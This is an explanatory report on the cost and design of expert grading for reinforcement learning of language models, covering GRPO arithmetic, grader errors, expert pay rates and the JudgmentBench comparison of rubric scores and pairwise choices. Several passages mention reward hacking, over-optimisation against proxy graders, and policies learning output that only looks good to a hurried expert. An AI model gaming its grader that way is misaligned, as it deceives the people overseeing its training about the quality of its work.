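# Expert grading of reinforcement learning rollouts: cost, scale and the alternatives

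## How a grade becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a grader scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus and then to answer instructions by imitating examples. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained using scores from a model of people's preferences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as taking a growing share of the computing that goes into frontier models.

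A program can grade a sum or a piece of code, but no program can reliably tell whether a contract protects the client or whether a short story is any good. For tasks like these, the designers of a training run have to decide how to get a qualified person's judgement into the score. The person might grade the model's attempts one by one. More cheaply, they could provide labels, corrections or written criteria that another model uses to grade attempts no human reads.

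The policy is the model being trained. A task is a prompt plus a way to grade the answer. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at one task, and it can be a single paragraph or the long transcript of an agent that opened files, ran code and wrote a report. The reward is the number a rollout receives, and training adjusts the policy to increase it. Older programs that learned to balance poles or play Atari games often received a reward after each move. Lambert explains that language models usually receive one reward for the whole response.

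### One training step

In one task from the experiments in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), a model is given a research proposal and writes a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. A training step on this task has four parts.

1. The policy writes several plans for the same proposal. It picks each word with some randomness, so the plans differ.
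2. A grader gives each plan a reward.
3. The algorithm turns the rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better or worse a rollout did than the other attempts at the same task.
4. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, so that plans with a positive advantage become more probable and plans with a negative one less so.

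The next step starts again with the altered policy and fresh rollouts. A real step covers many tasks at once.

Algorithms differ mostly in how they do the third part. One widely used choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the average of the group as its yardstick. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

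A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean.

Suppose an expert grades four plans 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, so the grades differ from it by −0.3, 0, 0 and 0.3. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.212, gives advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

The fourth part of the step uses these numbers as multipliers. For each token in a plan (a word or a piece of one), the algorithm computes the parameter change that would make the token more probable, then multiplies that change by the plan's advantage. In Lambert's notation, the update is proportional to Ψ ∇ log π, where π is the probability the policy assigns to its output and Ψ is the score, here the advantage. The update therefore makes the plan graded 0.8 more probable and the plan graded 0.2 less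 probable. The two middling plans contribute nothing to the update, although the expert spent just as long reading them.

GRPO keeps each policy update small in two ways. It limits how much a rollout can contribute to the training objective once its probability has shifted beyond a set range, and it adds a penalty as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself.

The signal is coarse because every token in the best plan gets the same 1.41, including the tokens of its weakest paragraph. DeepSeek also tried grading each reasoning step separately, which gives a finer signal but needs many more grades.

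GRPO and similar algorithms also use each grade only briefly, because they learn from the policy's recent output and do not store old scores for reuse. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's first well-known reasoning model, each step used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts in total, and the first model in the report trained for 10,400 steps. Training used each rollout only once. Discarding a grade after a single update matters little when the grader is automated, but it is a greater loss when a person has to produce each grade.

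### What one wrong grade does

If the expert misreads the last plan and grades it 0.2 instead of the 0.8 it deserved, the mean falls to 0.35 and the standard deviation to 0.15. This one mistake changes every advantage in the group.

| Plan | Correct grade | Advantage | Grade with one error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | −1.41 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
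| Fourth | 0.8 | 1.41 | 0.2 | −1 |

The policy now moves away from its best plan just as strongly as from its worst. It also moves towards two mediocre plans that should have had no effect, even though the expert graded both correctly. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so an error in one grade also changes the advantages of other plans.

The same arithmetic makes some errors harmless. If an expert marks every plan 0.1 too low, the subtraction removes the shift. If the expert uses only the middle of the scale, the division stretches the grades out again. Inconsistent grading within a group does cause harm. Suppose four plans are equally good, but a strict expert gives two of them 0.4 and a lenient colleague gives the other two 0.6. The advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the policy learns to prefer the plans the lenient expert graded.

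Dividing by the standard deviation of the grades can give a tiny difference between plans as much weight as a large one. Grades of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Graders are not precise enough for such small differences to be reliable. When Ye and Benton had a strong language model grade the same short story repeatedly in place of an expert, its scores varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Some researchers omit the division for reasons like this. Lambert is cautious about omitting it because that also reduces the weight of hard questions where only a few attempts succeed, and those attempts may be the most instructive.

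Pass-or-fail grades show how much is at stake on hard questions. If 8 of 16 rollouts pass, each pass gets an advantage of 1 and each failure −1. If only one passes, it gets about 3.87 and the failures about −0.26 each. A grader who wrongly passes one bad answer in a group of failures has therefore given the policy a very strong push in the wrong direction. A grader who overlooks the one good answer has thrown the group away, because sixteen identical rewards contain no comparison. (The formula would then divide zero by zero. Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), and every advantage comes out as zero.)

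This is why people who build training tasks care about difficulty. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 of them, at start-ups and AI labs, for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Several wanted the policy to succeed on a task at least 2 to 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts.

### Tasks a program can grade, and tasks it cannot

For mathematics and code, a short program can grade rollouts. DeepSeek's reasoning models had to put the final answer to a maths problem in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A person writes the answer or test once, and the software can then use it to grade any number of rollouts at almost no further cost.

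Where such checks exist, developers tend to prefer them because they are more reliable as well as cheaper. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using only prompts with an unambiguous programmatic check, to avoid training a separate grading model whose errors might overwhelm the training signal. DeepSeek did not use learned graders for its reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which the policy scores well by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task properly.

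Automated checks can grade a wide range of tasks. Barber and Denain describe a copy of a holiday-rental site where the policy must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates, and a spreadsheet program where the grader compares a pivot table with a reference solution. But a check covers only what its author thought to check. One of their interviewees pointed out that among programs that pass the same unit tests, some are plainly better engineered than others.

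Other work can't be checked this way. Two competent lawyers will draft the same indemnity clause differently, and a weakness in one version may not show until the parties are in dispute. A program could check facts in medical advice, but a good answer must also be complete, put the urgent thing first and suit the patient. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places medicine and much of science in this class because quality there depends on several criteria at once, with no single right answer to match. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists creative writing among the questions without a definitive answer, which DeepSeek passed to a learned grader. A research plan could in principle be tested by running the experiment, but that might take months, which is too long for a training step.

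Ye and Benton call such tasks "fuzzy" and give two reasons why supervising them is hard. Sometimes no human is able to judge the output. In other cases, a qualified person could judge each output well, but the model produces far more of them than qualified people have time to read. Ye and Benton are concerned with the second problem, which is also the relevant one for anyone considering expert grading.

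### Where human judgement can enter

In direct expert grading, a human expert reads and scores the same rollouts the policy learns from, and the score goes into the advantage formula with no model in between. The idea predates language models. Lambert's history mentions COACH, an algorithm that fed a person's approval or disapproval of an agent's behaviour into the advantage.

Experts can instead judge a sample of outputs before reinforcement learning starts. These offline expert labels, often choices between two answers to the same prompt, are used to train a reward model, which predicts the grade a human would give. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number instead of text, and it is trained to give a higher number to the answer people preferred. It then grades every rollout. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and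 OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for it in 2022.

A reward model prepared in advance is trained only on an earlier model's output, and the policy keeps changing. Developers can therefore have experts label the current policy's rollouts at intervals, and update the grader before training continues. Ye and Benton decide when to do this by watching for over-optimisation, the point after which the automated reward still rises while the expert's opinion of the outputs falls. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of this loop in which the reward model trains on new samples from the policy mixed with 10 per cent of older data.

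Experts can also write down what they look for and have an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade rollouts, do the grading. Wolfe's overview for practitioners, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, distinguishes judges that score one answer on a scale, pick the better of two, or work from a reference answer. The expert can supply a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that is often specific to one task. The judge marks the criteria one at a time or weighs them together to reach a reward. Gunjal and colleagues observe that grading a maths problem against a known answer is equivalent to using a rubric with a single criterion. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), an LLM judge grades sections of academic papers and continuations of stories with rubrics, and GRPO trains the model that wrote them on the results.

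Reward models and LLM judges are both proxy rewards, which are automated rewards that stand in for the expert's judgement. When an expert grades rollouts directly, any grading errors are the expert's own, but a proxy can give a rollout a reward that the expert would disagree with, and the expert may never see that rollout.

The last group who can supply judgement are the users of the finished product. Live user feedback includes explicit ratings, suggestions that a programmer accepts or deletes, edits to a draft, and whatever the user types next. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on these follow-up messages by sorting them into levels of satisfaction. An enthusiastic question that builds on the answer counts as positive, while a bare request for the next item counts as neutral unless the answer was clearly good or poor. Users judge the answer they received and know their own situation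 better than a hired grader does, but they may have come to the model because they could not judge the subject themselves.

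## What it would cost for experts to grade every rollout

Two short formulas give the bill for direct expert grading:

grades needed = tasks × group size × passes

cost = grades needed × minutes per grade × hourly rate / 60

A run with 1,250 tasks, a group size of 16 rollouts per task and five passes through the whole set of tasks needs 100,000 grades. Ye and Benton used the same order of magnitude of grades when they trained models directly on grades from a stronger language model standing in for an expert, so 100,000 is a fair size for a research run.

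Law offers usable figures for the minutes and the hourly rate. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to assess legal work written by a language model. The lawyers took a median of 4.73 minutes to score one piece against a rubric. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $125 an hour for those who came through a data company and $1,000 an hour for those at two large firms. Both rates are notional, since much of the work was pro bono.

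At that pace, 100,000 grades take about 7,900 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person. They cost about $985,000 at the lower rate and $7.9 million at the higher one.

A large AI company could easily afford the lower sum. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a contract for training tasks often runs to six or seven figures a quarter. But 100,000 rollouts is a small run by commercial standards. Training the first model in DeepSeek's R1 report took about 5.3 million rollouts, with 512 in each of 10,400 steps. At the lawyers' pace, experts would need 420,000 hours to grade them all, which would cost $52 million or $420 million depending on the rate. DeepSeek graded those rollouts with automatic rules and paid almost nothing per grade.

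### Why five minutes is too low

Estimates based on the median time understate the cost, because slow cases account for much of it. If every lawyer in JudgmentBench had worked at the median pace, the full set of rubric scores and comparisons would have taken about 170 hours. The recorded total was 242 hours and 15 minutes, even though the researchers excluded the times of 56 records that ran over half an hour. The longest of those lasted 3,244 minutes, more than two days, presumably because someone left the page open without working. If rubric scoring alone overran by the same 42 per cent, the 100,000 grades would take about 11,200 hours and cost $1.4 million at $125 an hour.

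Longer rollouts change the figure far more. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, put the average transcript on a frontier training task at around 100,000 tokens and expected it to reach half a million within a year. All three work at Mechanize, which builds and sells such tasks. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, the length of a novel, and would take five hours to read at 250 words a minute. Half a million tokens would take 25 hours.

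Few graders would read the whole transcript. An engineer judging an agent's change to a program could start with the finished code and check the transcript only where something looked odd. She would still have to understand the relevant part of the program, the purpose of the change and what the agent's tests covered. Doing that in half an hour would be quick, and two hours would be reasonable.

| Time per grade | Expert hours for 100,000 rollouts | Cost at $125 an hour | Cost at $1,000 an hour |
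|---|---|---|---|
| 4.73 minutes | 7,900 | $985,000 | $7.9 million |
| 30 minutes | 50,000 | $6.25 million | $50 million |
| 2 hours | 200,000 | $25 million | $200 million |

### The wait before each update

The cost estimate covers throughput, the number of grades a given budget can buy. Latency, the delay between a rollout and its grade, is a separate problem that extra spending does less to solve.

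AI developers can buy expert time in large quantities. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to prepare training material for AI developers, logged 2.5 million expert hours in the second quarter of 2026. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, gave the figure in Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. The 7,900 hours in the example are about 0.3% of that total.

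Grading a single training step of 512 rollouts, at 4.73 minutes each, takes about 40 expert-hours, and the algorithm cannot update the policy until it is done. One expert would need a working week. Forty experts could finish in about an hour, but only by splitting up the rollouts for some tasks, and any difference in strictness between graders would then distort the advantages. It is safer for one expert to grade all 16 rollouts for a task. The step has 32 tasks, so 32 experts would need about 76 minutes, and adding more experts would not shorten that.

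The 100,000 rollouts make up 195 such steps. At 76 minutes a step, grading them takes 246 hours, or about 31 eight-hour days, if all 32 experts start each step together and nobody is slow. Somebody usually will be slow, since roughly one record in 55 in JudgmentBench took more than half an hour, which would mean about nine in every step of 512 rollouts. A run of 10,400 steps would need 18 months of round-the-clock shifts.

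Expensive hardware sits idle while the experts grade, unless the developer has other work for it. The developer could keep training while grades come in, but each grade would then apply to output from an older policy, and GRPO and similar algorithms depend on recent output. Taking fewer training steps, with more rollouts in each, would reduce the number of waits. The grading would cost the same, but the policy would be updated on the experts' grades fewer times.

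### A budget for each rollout

Ye and Benton study outputs that people could judge if they had the time, whereas much writing on AI supervision concerns outputs too subtle for any human to judge. They cite the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who argues that outputs people could judge with enough time deserve more attention than they get. A company could in principle understand almost any single action by a model if it spent its whole budget investigating it, but it has a great many actions to oversee. So it must set an oversight budget per action, the amount of human labour it will use to check each one, and that amount determines which flaws it misses.

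Turning the cost formula round gives the budget in minutes:

minutes per grade = 60 × total budget / (grades needed × hourly rate)

At $125 an hour, $1 million buys 8,000 hours of expert grading. That is 4.8 minutes each for 100,000 rollouts, 48 minutes each for 10,000, or eight hours each for 1,000. A lawyer with 48 minutes may notice that an indemnity clause stops working if another company takes over the client. With five minutes, she will probably miss it and give the draft a good grade. The policy then learns to write drafts that look good in a five-minute read, which is somewhat different from learning to draft well.

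A designer with a large budget can still get poor grading by spreading it over too many rollouts, which leaves experts too little time for each. It makes sense to set both the number of rollouts and the time per rollout before recruiting anyone.

### What experts charge

The $125 rate is close to what Mercor pays on average. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report from September 2026, gives the average as $111 an hour according to the company's site and around $125 according to Foody. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, from the same month, gives about $105.

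Pay rates in individual advertisements vary widely, and the highest come from Surge AI, a competitor of Mercor. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites several other rates from Bloomberg, and a January 2026 Wall Street Journal report in Mint describes contractors paid nearer the bottom of the range.

| Work | Pay per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital partners (Surge AI) | up to $1,000 | Al Bayan |
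| Management consultants and investment bankers (Surge AI) | $300 to $500 | Al Bayan |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Doctors (Mercor) | $110 to $250 | Dagens PS |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Lawyers (Mercor) | $60 to $150 | Dagens PS |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Video editor (Mercor) | up to $45 | Mint |
| Average AI trainer, all kinds of work | $31 | Dagens PS |

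Many of these rates are maximums from job adverts, and recruiters have an incentive to advertise their highest figure. Pay can also vary as much by platform as by profession. On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tracker run by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, listed median advertised rates for law, medicine and finance of $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. A budget that specifies only "a professional" could therefore be wrong by a factor of twelve.

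The developer also pays more than the expert receives. Foody says Mercor adds a margin to what it pays the expert, which would be $1,500 for a ten-hour task at $150 an hour. According to Dagens PS, the company pays out over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and passed $2 billion in annualised gross revenue in June. Judging by those figures, customers seem to pay somewhat over a third more than the experts get. On that basis, the $985,000 in the example becomes about $1.35 million. Large developers can avoid the margin by recruiting directly. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that OpenAI is building an in-house team for human data and that xAI has advertised for its own tutors since it launched.

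An analyst at the data firm PitchBook estimates that the whole market is worth at least $17 billion, according to Gold's February 2026 CNN report, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*. Mercor was then paying out just over $1 million a day, about a quarter of the September figure. By July it was trying to raise $500 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to Nieva (2026) in *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd*. The figures for individual firms are uncertain. Kourabi and Patel put the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, an older supplier, above $1.4 billion, whereas Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, cite a Bloomberg report of about $870 million.

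Much of this information comes from people who sell expert labour. Foody claims that demand is three to four times what Mercor can supply, but his audience includes possible recruits and investors. Barber and Denain's range of $200 to $2,000 per training task is more reliable, because people who build tasks for sale and a researcher at a company that trains models gave similar figures.

The size of the market doesn't show how much direct grading contractors do, because they also design tasks, write example solutions and specify how a program or another model should score attempts. Kourabi and Patel say contractors grade models' solutions only "in some cases".

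### Expert time against computing

Whether $10 a grade is a lot depends partly on what the rollout cost to produce. Erdil and colleagues estimate that cost from a market price. In August 2025 xAI charged $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4, so hardware that generates training rollouts could instead have earned that much from customers. At that price, a rollout of 500,000 tokens costs $7.50. A group of 64 rollouts costs $480 per task in one training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs.

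Critics think this estimate is too high for a typical task. Companies charge customers more than the computing costs them, perhaps three times as much, and developers also train on many smaller tasks that need fewer than 500,000 tokens. One rival estimate puts a long rollout at between 10 cents and $1. Defenders of the higher estimate reply that 500,000 tokens is not unusual for hard software work, where transcripts often run into the millions. On the hardest software tasks, the two sides' estimates are much closer. The group size is also questionable, since Erdil and colleagues take 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's report gives 16 rollouts per question, which would cut the cost from $480 to $120.

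Foody said Mercor trained the open model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 professional tasks with about $500,000 of computing, or about $278 a task. The total is a vendor's round number, but the cost per task falls between the two camps' figures.

Erdil and colleagues used their estimate to argue that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, since it makes little sense to run costly hardware on cheap tasks. Mechanize would profit if developers paid that much. A critic expected the average price to be at most a tenth of that. Barber and Denain's range is mostly below the Mechanize prediction, and Foody has since mentioned $2,000 as a price for legal tasks, within a range of $50 to $10,000.

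When experts grade rollouts directly, their time usually costs more than the computing, even at the high computing estimate of $7.50. That amount buys 3.6 minutes of an expert's time at $125 an hour, or 27 seconds at $1,000 an hour.

| Rollout and how the expert grades it | Computing, at $15 per million tokens | Expert, at $125 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A short plan, 10,000 tokens with its reasoning, graded in 4.73 minutes | $0.15 | $9.85 |
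| An agent transcript of 500,000 tokens, graded in an hour | $7.50 | $125 |
| The same transcript, with two minutes spent on the finished product alone | $7.50 | $4.17 |

Expert time costs about 66 times as much as computing for the short plan and 17 times as much for the transcript that gets a proper review. Expert time is cheaper than computing only in the last row, where the agent does a great deal of work and the expert glances at the result. A glance can be enough to check a chart or a single figure, but for a program or a contract, the cost is low only because the expert hasn't properly reviewed the work.

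If each of the 1,800 tasks in Mercor's run had produced 100 rollouts, experts would have had 180,000 to grade. At half an hour per rollout and $150 an hour, the grading would have cost $13.5 million, compared with $500,000 for the computing.

Comparisons of whole budgets seem to conflict on whether labelling or computing costs more. Zhu and Kang estimate that in 2024 the revenue of the main labelling companies was about 3.1 times the cost of computing for the leading models. In one of their examples, training SkyRL-SQL, a model for writing database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 annotations that they value at $60,000. In another, MiniMax-M1 used $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 training samples. If people had labelled those samples at $100 each, the labels would have cost 28 times as much as the computing, but the $100 is a guess and MiniMax does not itemise its labelling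 costs.

Barber and Denain conclude the opposite, that spending on computing far exceeds spending on training tasks. They compare a reported discussion at Anthropic about spending over $1 billion in a year on environments with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Zhu and Kang count only the final training run of each model and leave out the experiments before it, while the $19 billion covers research computing generally. Zhu and Kang's comparison is therefore more relevant to someone planning one run, and Barber and Denain's is more relevant to a company deciding whether it can afford experts at all.

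### Arguments over direct grading

Public accounts don't make clear whether any developer has had qualified people grade every rollout in a large training run for a language model. Gold describes Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who used to teach at Stanford and now grades medical answers through Mercor. According to Gold, experts like her write a rubric and grade responses with it, and the model then trains to get good grades. This could mean that the experts' grades are used directly as rewards, that the grades train a reward model, or that a language model applies the rubric. Barber and Denain found that the grader in a modern training environment is typically automated. Ye and Benton had every rollout graded at the scale of 100,000, but their "expert" was a version of Claude Opus.

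The argument for having experts grade every rollout is mostly about quality. Ye and Benton measure every cheaper method against training on the expert's own grades, which they treat as the upper limit because the policy can't exploit flaws in a substitute for the expert. They also call this training "not practically tractable" for language models, so they study the cheaper methods.

Foody similarly argues that in most fields only people can measure work at the edge of what models can do, and that a model asked to write criteria for its own mistakes may get half of them wrong. He sells expert labour, so this view is to be expected, but even he does not propose grading everything by hand. In the process he describes, 100 rollouts are scored against a rubric, and people help to check the scores on about ten.

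His customers prefer this because a task with a built-in grader can be reused, whereas the algorithm discards a direct grade after one update. On the Mechanize assumptions, a $2,000 task is used for 64 rollouts in each of five runs, which comes to $6.25 per rollout regardless of transcript length. Erdil and colleagues, whose company builds such tasks, think it is better to have domain experts spend months on them than to use large numbers of cheap contractors.

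The formula leaves out the cost of supervision. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is not especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher worried that contractors would secretly hand the job to a language model. Mercor has caught some doing that, according to Mint, and requires its contractors to install time-tracking software. When this goes undetected, the developer pays a lawyer's hourly rate for automated grading. The people who oversee the 7,900 hours of grading therefore need expertise too.

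Expert grading may become more worthwhile as models grow. If larger models learn more from each graded rollout, developers of very capable systems may do best with far fewer labels, each costing far more. At least one experiment has found that larger models learn more efficiently in reinforcement learning. If a policy could learn from 1,000 grades instead of 100,000, the same $985,000 would pay for nearly eight hours of expert time per grade, enough to test a piece of software properly or follow up every citation in a brief.

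Foody reports that the run on 1,800 tasks raised GLM 4.7's score on corporate law from 4.7 to 26.6 per cent, which suggests that a model can learn a good deal from few tasks. But each task still needed many rollouts, and every rollout needed a grade. For the argument to hold, the number of grades has to fall as well as the number of tasks.

Longer grading would also increase the wait. At eight hours a rollout, one expert would need more than three working weeks to grade a group of 16. A developer could save time by dividing the group among several experts, but would then have to make sure they all grade to the same standard.

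## Choosing what to ask the expert for

A designer can ask experts for marks, for a choice between two drafts, for points on set criteria, or for written comments. These take different amounts of time, and the policy can learn more from some than from others. Experts who divide up a group of rollouts need a common standard of strictness only if they give marks, and an expert choosing the better of two drafts does not need a scale.

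### A score for the whole output

An expert can give the whole output a single score, say from 1 to 5. The score goes straight into the advantage formula, but it leaves out the expert's reasons, and one expert may give a 4 where another would give a 3.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured how much the choice between scores and comparisons matters by having the same experts do both. Fifteen specialists judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as brush technique and composition. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the experts produce the same ranking and 0 when their rankings have nothing in common. W was 0.697 for rankings based on scores and 0.795 for rankings based on comparisons. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and gave 3,750 scores, but comparisons kept their advantage when the researchers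 equalised the number of judgements.

Comparisons rank outputs without showing how good they are, so an expert comparing four poor plans can only say which is least bad. Zhao and colleagues recovered absolute scores by anchoring the comparisons to paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on. GRPO has less need of absolute scores, because its advantages don't depend on them, but a designer still needs some to decide whether the policy is good enough to stop training.

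### A choice between two outputs

A choice needs a further step before it can serve as a reward. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which gives each output a score θ so that

P(A beats B) = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the experts' choices most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so by convention the scores sum to zero.

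Suppose twelve lawyers compare drafts A and B, and nine prefer A. The odds are 3 to 1, so θ_A − θ_B is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Twelve lawyers then compare B with C, and nine prefer B. Setting B's score to 0 gives A a score of 1.10 and C a score of −1.10. The model predicts that A would beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90 per cent of the time, although nobody has compared them. The advantage formula converts these scores to 1.22 for A, 0 for B and −1.22 for C.

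If a draft wins all its comparisons, the model's best-fitting score for it is infinite. This happens very often when one expert judges each pair once. The designer can add a penalty that pulls scores towards zero, or use each draft's share of wins as its reward.

Developers more often use the Bradley-Terry formula to train a reward model, so that the gap between its scores for two answers predicts which one people will choose. Other methods can work as well or better. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), ordinary classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models. Designers can also collect both scores and choices. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Nvidia researchers added choices to an existing set of scores and combined the two training methods. The resulting reward model ranked first among more than 140 models in a public ranking.

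People can often choose between two items faster than they can score one. In the small survey in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took about 25 seconds to score an abstract painting and 14 to compare two. For representational paintings, the times were 29 and 8 seconds. But *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant saving for image captions, which people rated in about ten seconds, much of it spent reading. Its explanation is that comparing saves more time when the judgement takes more thought.

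### Lawyers judging by both methods

The 4.73 minutes in the cost estimates came from the half of the JudgmentBench experiment in which 51 lawyers scored drafts against rubrics. In the other half, Yang and colleagues had the same lawyers choose between drafts, to test whether choices or rubric scores better identified good legal work.

The 30 tasks came from a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. They included revising an indemnification clause and drafting questions for potential jurors. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. A draft earned points for required content and lost points for faults such as invented facts.

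Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the drafts at three levels of quality. Its prompt listed six attributes, including precision, completeness and nuance, and set them all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". For each task, a lawyer received one draft from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. Lawyers alternated methods from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices in total.

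| Measure | Choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the draft meant to be better | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Tasks with "good" ranked above "intermediate" | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks with "excellent" ranked above "good" | 83% | 53% |
| Median minutes per judgement | 1.92 | 4.73 |

Choices did better on both measures of accuracy, but the gap was far larger for the rank correlation. The win rate counts each lawyer's judgement separately, and guessing would give 0.5. For the rank correlation, the researchers pooled all the judgements on a task before ranking the three levels. Pooling cancels out many individual mistakes. Each pair of levels in a task had 17 choices on average. If 17 independent lawyers are each right 66.9 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 93 per cent of the time.

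Pooling helps rubric scores less, because every lawyer uses the same criteria. If the criteria favour the wrong draft, averaging more scores only makes the wrong order more certain. The rank correlation also moves in large steps when there are only three levels, so swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

The win rate matters more for direct expert grading, where the policy would normally learn from one expert's view of each rollout. A single lawyer's choice went against the intended order about a third of the time. Getting 17 opinions per pair would reduce the error, but would take 33 minutes of expert time per pair at the median pace.

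Comparing rollouts in pairs can also take longer overall than scoring them with a rubric, even though each comparison is quicker. A group of 16 rollouts contains 120 pairs. Comparing them all would take 3.8 hours at the lawyers' pace, while scoring all 16 rollouts with a rubric would take 76 minutes. JudgmentBench avoids this problem because three drafts make only three pairs. With larger groups, a designer can skip some pairs. Zhao and colleagues used half the possible pairs, and a simulation suggested that the resulting ranking would correlate at 0.986 with one based on all of them.

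### How far to trust the result

Length is the main reason for doubt. The draft meant to be better was also longer in 99.3 per cent of comparisons, and a typical "excellent" draft was twice as long as an "intermediate" one. Length clearly influenced the lawyers, but they did not simply pick the longer draft, or they would have matched the intended order almost every time.

To measure how much length affected the lawyers' choices, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of them to repeat 300 comparisons with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent draft and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer. If the weaker draft had been 100 words shorter than the excellent one, for example, it became about 100 words longer. The excellent draft's win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent.

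The researchers then separated the effect of length, L, from everything else, Q, by assuming that being longer helps a draft as much as being shorter hurts it:

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66 per cent of the original 20.3-point advantage over guessing, with a confidence interval of roughly 44 to 94 per cent. If the drafts had been equally long, the excellent one would have won about 57 per cent of the time, not far above the 54.2 per cent for rubric scores. However, the two figures cover different sets of drafts, and only the 57 per cent is adjusted for length.

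Some of the length effect may reflect a preference for better work. A memo that covers more exceptions is longer and often more useful, and the rewritten drafts may have improved as they got longer. Either way, a policy trained on these choices would probably learn to write more, and the designer would have to check whether the extra text was worth reading.

Another weakness is how the drafts were made to differ in quality. The prompt raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but muddled. When the researchers mixed strengths and weaknesses within drafts, a language model judge still did better with choices than with rubrics, by 0.58 to 0.45, but no lawyers judged those drafts. In the main experiment, lawyers with at least 20 years' experience preferred the draft meant to be better only 55.7 per cent of the time, compared with 74.3 per cent for those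 with four to seven years. The most senior lawyers may have had a different idea of quality from the one in the prompt, or been less impressed by length.

The rubrics may also have been poor tests of these drafts, and different ones might have done better. When two drafts were compared on a single criterion, they received the same points about three-quarters of the time. Even between excellent and intermediate drafts, the better one earned more points on a criterion only 14.1 per cent of the time and fewer 10.5 per cent of the time. In a sample of five rubrics, 80 per cent of the items did match one of the six qualities in the prompt, mostly completeness. But a competent model can cover the required points in drafts at all three levels, and criteria that check for those points then can't separate a good treatment from an excellent one.

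Language models showed a pattern similar to the lawyers'. All eight models tested as judges did better with choices than with rubrics, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.890 with choices and 0.465 with rubrics. GPT-5.4 gave better drafts more points for content but also deducted more from them, an average of 3.0 points from excellent drafts and 1.9 from intermediate ones.

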